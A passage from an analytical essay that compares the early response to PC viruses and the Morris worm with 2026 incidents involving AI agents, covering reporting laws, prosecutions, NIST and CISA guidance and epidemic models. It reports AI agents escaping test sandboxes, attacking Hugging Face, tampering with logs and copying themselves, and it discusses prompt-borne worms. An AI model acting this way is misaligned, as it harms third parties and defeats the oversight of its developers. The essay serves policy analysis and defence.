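If OpenAI had followed practice 7, it would have had to show that its sandboxes could contain the agents before they resumed after the July 4 breakdown. Practice 5 would have discouraged it from deleting the agents' notes without keeping copies. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept any, but the investigators evidently had plenty of other records.

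The guidance fits a worm less well because it covers only incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. Under a footnote, actions caused by hostile text planted in an agent's input count as instructed, so they cannot be the primary cause of such an incident. The guidance therefore excludes both a worm that spreads through prompts and a replicator that a criminal orders to spread. The agencies would presumably treat both as ordinary cybersecurity incidents, for which older NIST guidance exists. But the first responder may not know for days whether somebody instructed the agent, and should not have to find out before knowing which procedure applies.

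Victims get little from the NIST guidance either. Parnes (2026) argues in an opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that it leaves them dangerously exposed. The guidance says AI companies should coordinate with the people they have harmed and accept reports from them, but it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, so victims appear in it as people to contact. It would not have told Hugging Face how to find out whose agents were attacking it.

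At the start of December, CISA partly filled this gap with advice for defenders. Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the guidance responds to more widespread AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure. CISA has fewer people to help the affected organizations apply it. About 1,000 employees had left CISA by September, according to Starks (2026) in *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*.

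### What Congress heard

Two subcommittees examined the problem at the House Oversight Committee's *Defend, Detect, Disclose* hearing on 2 December 2026. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, used three recent cyber incidents and one technology outage to argue that US institutions were not ready. In his written testimony, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership* (2026), he asked Congress to "shore up our institutions".

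The reporting problem he describes resembles what happened with WANK. Lexie White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* quotes him as saying that without a general system for reporting incidents to the government, they "might be reported in some soda straw way", so that each official sees a narrow part of the picture. He also said that the government "needs to stand in" for the many organisations that cannot afford to respond on their own. PC owners had this second problem in 1988, and CERT was never meant to solve it.

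Not everyone at the hearing wanted the government to take the lead. Nancy Mace, who chairs one of the subcommittees, suggested that private organisations might have to lead. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that attacks produced too much data, too fast, for people to react unaided, and urged defenders to let AI find and contain intruders. His company sells such systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, traced the summer's incidents to human decisions, pointing out that people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and supervised the runs (Johnson, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, 2026).

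Private leadership worked reasonably well against Shai-Hulud, where one company controlled the registry and had a strong incentive to protect it. It worked badly between OpenAI and Hugging Face because each company held half the evidence and neither had a duty to look for the other half. A worm that spread across several agent platforms would be more like the second case, with more companies involved.

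### Signs of a failing response

People can test before an emergency whether they know whom to contact. A hosting company or model-sharing site could send each large AI company a few lines from its logs and ask whether that company's agents produced them. If the answer takes a week, as it effectively did in July 2026, it will come too late to help stop an attack that lasts two and a half days. The test should take place on a weekend and use only published contact details, because some victims won't have a personal contact at the AI company. Nobody can answer the question for agents that run on open-weight models, so victims also need a public team that will take their case without an answer.

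Duplicated analysis is harmless, even helpful, as long as the groups compare results. It becomes a warning sign when their reports list different packages or machines and don't mention one another, or when five groups are analyzing the same sample and nobody is helping sites without an expert. With an adaptive worm, analysts could easily repeat the mistake of 1989 and describe one worm as several. They would need to share raw logs before each group settles on its own account.

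Conflicting advice does the most damage when it concerns steps that people cannot undo. If one organisation tells victims to cancel their tokens at once and another tells them to disconnect first, those who act in the wrong order may lose their files. Responders should agree in advance who gives the final instruction, and should sign it so that recipients can check where it came from. They should also send it through a channel the worm does not use. A prompt-borne worm travels through email and chat, where an infected assistant might summarise the warning for its owner or draft a false one, so the telephone lines that the 1988 meeting asked for would still be useful.

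## Making release a crime and reporting a duty

The emergency teams formed after the 1988 worm could advise people, but they could not punish the author of a virus or worm or make victims report anything. The United States already had a federal computer crime law when the worm appeared, and Britain passed one in 1990, but neither law required anyone to report a virus. Developers of the largest AI models have had a legal duty to report serious incidents only since August 2025.

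### The conviction of Robert Morris

The first American trial over a supposed virus took place under state law, a Texas computer sabotage statute that took effect on 1 September 1985. Three weeks later, somebody deleted 168,000 commission records at a Fort Worth securities firm that had just dismissed a programmer, Donald Burleson. A jury convicted him on 19 September 1988, and the judge gave him seven years' probation and ordered him to repay nearly $12,000. The prosecutor and CompuServe Magazine both called the program a virus, but a colleague testified that its automatic part never ran and that someone had started the deletion by hand.

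Morris's case was the first under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The Act, as set out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), punished anyone who intentionally accessed a "federal interest computer" without authorisation and damaged information or prevented authorised use, causing a loss of $1,000 or more. In the week after the worm, officials were unsure whether this covered a program that had only overloaded computers. An anonymous government source told reporters it was unclear whether Morris had intended to disrupt anything. The FBI also considered laws on wire fraud, malicious mischief and stored communications.

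A jury convicted Morris in January 1990, and the court entered judgment on 16 May. According to Kelty's *The Morris Worm* (2010), Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

On appeal, Morris argued that "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. He had meant to enter the computers but not to stop them working. The 1984 version of the Act had used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for what the intruder then did. In 1986 Congress replaced the first "knowingly" with "intentionally" and removed the second. The judges took this to mean that prosecutors had to prove intent only for the access.

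Morris also argued that he had permission to use some of the computers on the network and had at most exceeded that permission. The judges answered that he had not used the mail program and fingerd for their intended purpose, and that he had designed the worm to enter computers where he had no account.

The decision made it much easier to convict someone whose experiment got out of hand. Such a rule makes sense because people who write self-copying programs can seldom predict how much damage they will do. But it also puts a careless researcher and a saboteur under the same offence. Kelty thinks Morris looked more like an incompetent version of the researchers who expose flaws so that others will fix them. The judge could take that difference into account only in sentencing, and did not send him to prison.

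### The bills that failed

The 1986 Act was poorly suited to floppy-disk viruses. A PC counted as a federal interest computer only if the government or a financial institution used it, or if the offence involved computers in more than one state. It was also doubtful whether someone who handed over an infected disk had "accessed" every PC the disk later reached. GAO's *Internet Computer Virus* (June 1989) reported that 48 states had computer crime laws but that no federal law specifically targeted viruses.

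Two members of the House of Representatives, Wally Herger and Robert Carr, had already proposed a bill to punish anyone who knowingly put harmful commands into a program and gave it to a person who did not know about them. That wording suited viruses passed on by floppy disk, and it would have left researchers free to write viruses for study. Alvarez (1988) circulated its text on the VIRUS-L mailing list a month after the worm, in *Computer Virus Eradication Act of 1988*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Herger introduced it again in 1989 as H.R. 55.

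A CIA memo on one 1989 hearing records little conflict among the witnesses, so opposition doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. The witnesses agreed that no technical protection was certain to prevent another such incident. The House Subcommittee on Criminal Justice held its own hearing on H.R. 55 and a rival bill that November, published as *Computer virus legislation* (1990). But in August 1990, Stang wrote to the subcommittee that both bills "may have died" because of action elsewhere in Congress on a general crime bill (*NCSA Testimony on Virus Bills*, 1990). Congress amended the 1986 Act in September 1994 to cover anyone who knowingly transmitted harmful code, almost seven years after the University of Delaware found Brain.

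### Britain's new offence

Britain had no law against entering someone else's computer when Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, British Telecom's information service, in 1984 and 1985. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that typing a password created a false "instrument". The Court of Appeal overturned their convictions, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in April 1988.

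The Computer Misuse Act took effect on 29 August 1990, more than five years after the Prestel break-in. It made unauthorised access an offence in itself, with up to six months in prison. Unauthorised modification of a computer's contents carried up to five years if the offender intended to impair its operation. The offender did not need to have a particular computer in mind, which matters for viruses because the author of a virus rarely knows whose machines it will reach. But British prosecutors had to prove intent to impair, which the American judges in Morris's case decided was unnecessary.

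The AIDS disk appeared eight months before the new law took effect. In December 1989 somebody posted about 20,000 floppies, labelled as information about AIDS, to people on mailing lists that included subscribers to a British computer magazine. The program on the disk was a Trojan horse, not a virus. After a PC had started about 90 times, the program hid the user's files, scrambled their names and demanded at least $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. An enclosed leaflet had warned in small print that the program would interfere with other software if the user did not pay.

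British police traced the disks to Joseph Popp, an American biologist, and had him extradited from Ohio. Prosecutors could charge him with blackmail because the program demanded money. They could not have brought that charge against whoever wrote Stoned or Form. In November 1991 a judge found Popp mentally unfit to stand trial.

Christopher Pile, an unemployed programmer from Plymouth who called himself the Black Baron, wrote the viruses Pathogen and Queeg. He also wrote an engine that disguised viruses, as Dark Avenger's did, and hid infected files among programs on bulletin boards. In May 1995 he pleaded guilty to ten offences of unauthorised access and modification and one of inciting others to spread viruses. That November he received an 18-month prison sentence, the first in Britain for a virus writer.

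| Case | Offence | Relevant law in force | Outcome | Offence to outcome | Law to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burleson | September 1985 | September 1985 | convicted September 1988 | 3 years | 3 years |
| Morris | November 1988 | October 1986 | convicted January 1990 | 14 months | 3 years 3 months |
| AIDS disk | December 1989 | August 1990, too late to apply | unfit for trial, November 1991 | 23 months | none |
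| Pile | 1993–94 | August 1990 | sentenced November 1995 | about 2 years | 5 years 3 months |

### Whom the laws did not reach

By the time a court dealt with any of these people, their programs had done most of their damage. The laws could deter later authors, but only those who thought they might be identified and prosecuted, and often neither was likely.

Some virus writers did not hide their identity. When the Providence Journal-Bulletin telephoned one of Brain's authors in Lahore in May 1988, he said he had written the virus to track software he sold. Pakistan had no law against it. Richard Brandow, the Montreal publisher behind the Macintosh peace virus, told a newspaper that his message was good for the Macintosh community, and later estimated that 350,000 people had seen it. Aldus, whose packages had carried the virus, considered legal action.

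The problem continued well after the floppy disk era. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world by email, and investigators soon found a suspect in the Philippines. The country passed a computer crime law the following month but could not apply it retroactively, and prosecutors dropped the case.

Writing a virus was usually legal. Mark Washburn could publish his self-changing viruses, and Pile's offences were causing changes on other people's machines and encouraging other virus authors. In November 1988 Vern Ehlers, a Michigan state senator, proposed felony penalties for creating viruses as well as spreading them. Such a broad ban might have applied to antivirus researchers, who sometimes had to write test viruses. Since 2008 a narrower British law has banned making or supplying a program with the intent that someone use it to commit a computer crime. This intent requirement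 would also protect the researchers who built ClawWorm, as long as they kept it in the laboratory and did not intend anyone to misuse it.

No one had to report an infection, either. When the first Friday the 13th of 1988 passed quietly, Donn Parker of SRI said people would learn of any damage "only then if people whose computers go down talk about it". Software companies that shipped infected disks had no specific duty to notify a central body.

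### What AI developers have to report

Three laws impose a reporting duty on developers of the largest AI models, although New York's does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | the same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
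| EU AI Act | providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |

Both American laws also give developers only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report. Smaller developers of such models must report too, but do not face this penalty.

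New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that included the 72-hour deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also give the state three named contacts. Officials could call these contacts during an incident, but a victim would have to go through the officials.

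The EU duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies a year later. Under the voluntary code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### Whether an outbreak would count

An AI agent could copy itself to thousands of machines without triggering either American law. California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

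- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

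A cyberattack counts as "catastrophic" if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The 1988 worm would have fallen far short. Even the inflated figure of $97 million from John McAfee's trade group is less than a tenth of the $1 billion threshold.

California's legislators chose this limit deliberately. An Assembly analysis of the bill lists narrowing some kinds of incident "to those that actually result in harm" among the changes. A broader definition would produce reports of many minor failures, and officials might struggle to pick out the important ones. But a self-copying program is easiest to stop before it has hurt anyone, and the law requires no report at that stage unless deception is involved.

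KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety test the company was running. But the exclusion covers only deception in tests designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability. The main reason OpenAI did not have to report the attack is that nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. One could still argue that the agents' attempts to tamper with logs met the fourth definition.

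The European code comes closest to covering replicators. It gives companies five days to report cybersecurity breaches, which include a model sending out a copy of its own weights. But it applies only to companies that signed it, and the event must still be serious enough to count as an incident under the Act. A worm that spreads through prompts would not copy any weights, so companies would have to report it only if it caused serious harm in some other way.

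Even a report that arrives on time may not help the next victim, because California's law does not require officials to warn other companies. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The first anonymised annual summary is due in 2027. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it is only required to review developers' reports.

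### When nobody operates the model

The models most likely to spread on their own are probably too small for any of these laws to cover. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, has 27 billion parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the number it gave for the earlier Qwen3 models, training took 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is one-seventeenth of the American threshold and also below the European one. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

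If a criminal puts such a model on a stolen server and it keeps spreading after the criminal stops watching, the criminal is in the same position as Morris, who also lost control of a program he had released. The criminal is still to blame even though a language model chose the later targets. But investigators have to find this person, who may be in a country that will not extradite. The owners of the infected machines are victims, and none of the three AI laws requires them to report, though some must under other laws, such as those on stolen personal data.

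That leaves the model's developer, who may have published the files a year earlier and cannot see or recall the copies. Holding the developer responsible would give companies a reason to test a model for self-copying before they publish it, while they can still withhold it. But it would also make them responsible for any crime committed with a tool that thousands of people use lawfully. The RAISE Act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, which Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, describe as softening liability for matters outside the developer's control.

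If an agent starts to spread without any instruction, there may be nobody to convict under criminal law. Under the reasoning in Morris's case, prosecutors have to prove that a person intended the access, but not that they intended to cause damage. Morris intended to enter other people's computers. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told KQED that if a foreign state had attacked Hugging Face in the same way, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But OpenAI's staff had told their models to hack within a test, and there is no sign that anyone there intended them to enter Hugging Face.

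### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, 118 days after the company admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The suit is civil, so it does not require proof of criminal intent. It is the first court test of whether an AI developer is liable when its agents break into someone else's systems. A coalition of state attorneys general had written to OpenAI on 4 August about the attack, in a letter issued by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

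Bonta relies on two general laws, one against public nuisances and one against unfair competition, which includes deceptive business practices. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight and ignored signs that they had escaped, as Huo reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

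OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes how open the company has been. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" (quoted in Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026).

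Other companies' reports of similar escapes make an escape easier to foresee. OpenAI had also found its agents' notes on 4 July, days before the attack, which supports the claim that it had a warning. The nuisance claim looks more difficult because a public nuisance has to affect a community or a substantial number of people, and Hugging Face says the intruders reached five customer datasets and no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta points instead to the danger that further escapes could pose to critical infrastructure and the public.

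California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, but other ways of counting could make it far higher. Bonta also wants the court to order the return of money and profits and an end to the practices he describes. An order to end those practices could change how OpenAI tests its models, which none of the three reporting laws would have done in July.

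## How long the response took, and whether that would be fast enough now

The United States took almost seven years after Brain turned up at the University of Delaware to make it a crime to knowingly transmit harmful code, but it opened an emergency team five weeks after the 1988 worm. Both figures are response lags, the time from a stated starting event to the day a given part of the response was working. People can cite the first to show that the response to early viruses was slow, or the second to show that it was quick.

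### One response, many lags

The table counts calendar months where only the month matters, and days where both dates are exact.

| Starting event | Part of the response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Elk Cloner, early 1982 | first commercial antivirus products, 1987 by most accounts | 5 to 6 years |
| Cohen's first virus, November 1983 | CERT, December 1988 | 61 months |
| Brain at Delaware, October 1987 | Flushot, late 1987 | about 2 months |
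| Brain at Delaware | VIRUS-L, April 1988 | 6 months |
| Brain at Delaware | Virus Bulletin, July 1989 | 21 months |
| Brain at Delaware | Britain's Computer Misuse Act, August 1990 | 34 months |
| Brain at Delaware | CARO, December 1990 | 38 months |
| Brain at Delaware | WildList, July 1993 | 69 months |
| Brain at Delaware | US ban on knowingly sending harmful code, September 1994 | 83 months |
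| Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | CERT announced, 6 December 1988 | 34 days |
| Morris worm | NIST guide to setting up a response team, 1991 | 2 to 3 years |
| Morris II, March 2024 | US guidance on AI agent incidents, October 2026 | 31 months |
| OpenAI admits the Hugging Face attack, 21 July 2026 | the same guidance, 16 October 2026 | 87 days |

CERT opened almost seven years after Elk Cloner, 14 months after the Delaware outbreak and 34 days after the Morris worm. Elk Cloner is a poor starting point for measuring response times, because few people who could have organised a response had heard of it. The Delaware outbreak is a fairer one, because by then a university knew it had a virus, though Brain had already been spreading for at least a year.

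The quick parts of the response each depended on one person or one funder. Ross Greenberg wrote Flushot himself, Kenneth van Wyk ran VIRUS-L on a university computer, and DARPA paid for CERT. The slow parts needed competitors to trust one another with live viruses, researchers in many countries to send in reports, or a legislature to find time for a bill. CARO cost almost nothing to run but still took more than three years to form, probably because its members had to get to know one another first.

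General knowledge about viruses also spread slowly, although spreading it required nobody's agreement. In November 1989, 25 months after the Delaware outbreak, Spafford and colleagues complained that most writing on viruses was either highly theoretical or about particular viruses. Readers couldn't learn from either kind how viruses worked in general or how to protect themselves.

For AI agents, the table ends with the voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. The 87-day lag starts from OpenAI's admission, and would be 161 days if it started from 8 May, when one of the company's agents found that it could write files to an internal package service.

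The guidance came 31 months after Morris II, the laboratory worm that spread among email assistants, but that figure understates the delay because the guidance does not cover worms that spread through prompts. By December 2026, 33 months after Morris II, there was still no official guidance written for that kind of worm.

A document is also easier to produce than a team. The closest earlier match to the 2026 guidance is NIST's 1991 guide to setting up a response team, which *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) lists among the origins of today's procedures. NIST's guide came two to three years after the worm, so the government wrote its advice much faster in 2026. But CERT was answering calls within five weeks of the worm, and the 2026 guidance did not set up a team for companies to call. The guidance also tells companies to score the severity of incidents,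 while listing severity scores as an area for future work.

### When an outbreak dies out

Whether any of these lags was too long depends on how fast the virus spread in the meantime. In 1991 Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted the mathematics of human epidemics to computer viruses. According to *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007), they showed that a virus stays under control unless its infection rate exceeds a critical threshold.

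Their own model used a random network, but the threshold is easiest to derive if every machine has the same number of contacts, as in *A new metric for robustness with respect to virus spread* (2008). It needs four quantities:

- *k*, the number of contacts each machine has;
- *β*, the rate at which an infected machine infects any one of its contacts;
- *δ*, the rate at which people find and cure an infected machine;
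- *i*, the fraction of machines that are infected.

Infected machines get cured at the rate *δi*. A healthy machine has *k* contacts, of which a fraction *i* are infected, so it catches the virus at the rate *βki*. Since a fraction 1 − *i* of machines are healthy, the infected fraction changes at the rate

*βki*(1 − *i*) − *δi*.

Setting this to zero gives the level at which the outbreak settles, *i* = 1 − *δ*/(*βk*). That level is above zero only if *β*/*δ* is greater than 1/*k*. Below this threshold, people cure machines faster than the virus can infect new ones, and the virus dies out.

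In the office with the Stoned-type virus from the first section, suppose each PC sends one floppy a week to each of five others, and one floppy in fifty infects its recipient, so *k* is 5 and *β* is 0.02 a week. If users find an infection after 20 weeks on average, *δ* is 0.05 and *β*/*δ* is 0.4. This is above the threshold of 1/5, or 0.2, so the virus persists, with half the PCs infected in the long run. If users find infections after ten weeks instead, *β*/*δ* falls to 0.2 and the virus disappears, so halving the time to a cure reduces infections by far more than half.

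Most known viruses never turned up in a real incident. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* attributes this partly to many of them being below the threshold for spreading. They could copy themselves, but not often enough to replace the copies people removed.

The threshold can be much lower if a few machines have far more contacts than the rest. *Game-Theoretic Frameworks for Epidemic Spreading and Human Decision Making* (2021) gives a later formula for networks of any shape, in which the threshold is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the table recording which machines are connected. If every machine has *k* contacts, that eigenvalue is *k*, and the formula matches Kephart and White's result. If 10,000 agents connect only through one marketplace, the eigenvalue is the square root of 10,000, or 100, and the threshold is 0.01. If each agent instead had two contacts, about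 the average in the marketplace network, the threshold would be 0.5. A worm could therefore persist around the marketplace with a fiftieth of the infection rate it would need if contacts were spread evenly.

In certain idealised networks with very large hubs, the threshold vanishes. Protecting machines at random does not eradicate a virus in such networks, but *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* describes one model in which protecting 20% of the hubs was enough. A package marketplace or a model-sharing site is such a hub. It makes a worm harder to eliminate by cleaning individual agents, but easier to stop if the operator acts.

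### What 34 days would mean

Suppose that 1,000 machines are infected when an outbreak comes to light and that nothing slows it until a team is ready 34 days later. If the number of infections doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*D*).

Both doubling times used here are assumptions. The slow one, 60 days, represents a floppy-disk virus. This is rather fast for such a virus, since IBM's incident figures for 1990 fitted a doubling time of 4.7 months. The fast one, 3 days, represents a small replicator on household devices, for which Anthropic's researchers estimated a doubling time of days.

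A team that opened as quickly as CERT, in 34 days, would be early for an outbreak that doubles every 60 days but far too late for one that doubles every 3 days. Starting from 1,000 infections, the slower outbreak would reach nearly 1,500 in that time, and the faster one about 2.6 million.

Over the 87 days that the US agencies took to publish their guidance, the slow outbreak would grow 2.7-fold. The fast one would double 29 times and reach more than 500 billion machines, far more than exist. The formula assumes an endless supply of vulnerable machines, so it fails as they run out. In Kephart and White's model, it overstates infections by about 11% when they reach a tenth of their final level, and by a factor of two at half that level. It can fail much earlier if machines mostly have contact with the same few others, as PCs did, or if people begin cleaning up infections. An outbreak may also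 die out by chance while only a handful of machines are infected.

The same formula gives a rough deadline. To keep growth below tenfold, responders must act within about 3.3 doubling times, which is 200 days for the slow virus and ten days for the fast replicator. Van Wyk took slightly less than 200 days to start VIRUS-L after the Delaware outbreak. GitHub and the security companies did most of their work against the npm worm of September 2025 within nine days, but they knew from the first day which registry to clean.

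### Three readings of the record

A pessimist would say that almost every part of the response came after the emergency it was meant for. The 1988 worm was nearly gone within two days, a month before CERT opened. Newspapers printed guesses about Michelangelo in early 1992, and the WildList began 16 months later. By the time people could scan for Stoned, Jerusalem and Cascade, those viruses were so widespread that they persisted for years. If this is typical, the only defenses available in the first outbreak of AI agent software will be those built in response to earlier emergencies.

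A late response does limited harm if the virus spreads slowly. *Computers and epidemiology* (Kephart, White and Chess, 1993) found that even successful viruses spread far more slowly than some people had claimed. It also called central reporting and response within an organisation "an extremely effective defense". A company could get much of this benefit by telling its staff whom to phone, without waiting for CARO to agree on virus names. On this view, the response was about as large and as fast as the threat required.

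This is the better account of floppy-disk viruses in large companies, but it should not be applied much more widely. IBM's figures came from well-protected organisations, while home users and small firms often had nobody to call for help. The response also suited the threat partly by luck, because nobody in 1987 knew how slowly these viruses would spread.

PC viruses may also be the wrong precedent. Trent argues that organisations still follow procedures from about 1990, which assume that an attacker is slower than the responder and that removing an attack means deleting a file. Deleting a file does not help when an intruder is using a valid permission, or when a hostile prompt "will fire again tomorrow". He would keep the traditional steps, from preparation to lessons learned, but have organisations decide in advance when to isolate machines and switch off agents, so that responders can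 act without first contacting a lawyer.

Trent's history is too tidy, since the worm that led to CERT doubled about every half hour and outpaced the people fighting it. His practical advice is still sound, and it fits CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attack tools built on AI agents, which CISA had already dealt with in numerous incidents. According to CISA, these tools let attackers work faster, on more targets and by more routes, but don't change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports a similar view from experts who think established security measures and policies can largely control the risks of language models.

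If they are right, the list of tasks from the PC years still applies, but the timetable is misleading. This is truer of adaptive worms, which break into machines in familiar ways, than of prompt-borne worms, which use permissions that owners have already given their agents.

### What is faster now

Three things favour the attacker compared with 1988. Software now moves over networks instead of on disks that people carried. An adaptive worm can switch to another attack when one fails. Once somebody has published a model's weights, no company can withdraw the copies.

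Defenders are also faster now. In 1991, antivirus vendors mailed updates on floppy disks. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, compiles figures on how quickly people install security fixes. When Microsoft changed the default update setting for Windows XP in 2004, the share of up-to-date users rose from 5% to 90%. In 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, administrators fixed 80% of the servers within ten days and 92% within 23. Halstead and Righetti think these fixes were unusually quick because criminals were already exploiting the flaws. For widely used software in general, they estimate that 90% of machines get a fix within two weeks to three months.

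Two weeks is already too long against an outbreak that doubles every three days. Attackers can also use a fix to work out the flaw it repairs. According to the study, Anthropic's Mythos model produced demonstration attacks for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first 31 minutes after the fix came out. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect more capable models to help attackers most in the first weeks or months, while users are still installing fixes. Defenders should start to benefit after six to 12 months, as developers use AI to find flaws before releasing new software. Owners of smart ovens and TV boxes will probably benefit last, since many such devices seldom get updates.

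Emergency teams already exist today, whereas CERT had to start from nothing with four part-time staff. But in July 2026 these teams did not help OpenAI and Hugging Face find each other, so teams are less useful than they seem if nobody has told them whom to connect.

The largest gain for defenders may be that AI agents depend on a few companies. A model provider can refuse requests, a chat service can block a message, and a marketplace can remove a package. Nobody had similar control over floppy disks. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to add their own controls by limiting agents to approved network addresses and setting up automatic responses to defined situations. Johnson notes that the guidance also recommends involving senior executives more personally in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for a restart, when there is time to think, but a company would do better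 to let the automatic system pause the project and inform the executives afterwards.

These control points should work well against a prompt-borne worm that spreads through one marketplace, and reasonably well against a replicator that has to download a large model. A small replicator that copies its own model from one household device to another could avoid nearly all of them.

### WannaCry and NotPetya as a rival precedent

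The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya might be more useful than the viruses of 1987 for judging whether a response would be fast enough now. They damaged data on hundreds of thousands of machines, even though automatic updates, emergency teams and a large security industry already existed.

Both used EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows that the US National Security Agency had built by 2012 and kept secret. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it.

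| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| early in the year | The NSA warns Microsoft |
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | North Korea's WannaCry begins to spread |
| 27 June | Russia's NotPetya begins to spread |

WannaCry searched local networks and random internet addresses for vulnerable machines, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. It infected about 230,000 machines in seven hours, doubling about every 1.2 hours. Marcus Hutchins then registered a web address he had found in the code. The worm looked for that address before encrypting anything and stopped if it got an answer. Nobody knows for certain why its creators included this check.

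At that doubling time, keeping growth within the tenfold limit would have required a response within four hours. No new institution can form in four hours, so only what already existed could help. Microsoft's fix had been available for 59 days, and people who had installed it were safe from EternalBlue. Hutchins made his discovery quickly, but a worm without the check would have kept spreading.

NotPetya got into companies through Ukrainian accounting software that 80% of the country's firms used. It then spread only inside each company's network, apparently because its creators wanted to limit the damage to Ukraine. Multinational companies with Ukrainian offices were infected anyway. The shipping company Maersk came close to losing all its data, and one crucial server survived only because a power cut in Ghana had taken it offline. NotPetya also took passwords from the memory of infected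 machines and used them to enter others, including machines with Microsoft's patch. The adaptive worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 also tried stolen passwords, so patching would not be enough to stop either worm.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion to $4 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. The NotPetya figure is based mainly on one academic study, which added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue among businesses that depended on them. The study left out Ukrainian companies, which had most of the infections, but it may have counted sales that customers only postponed or took elsewhere. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's remark about lost GDP, gives only $2.6 billion.

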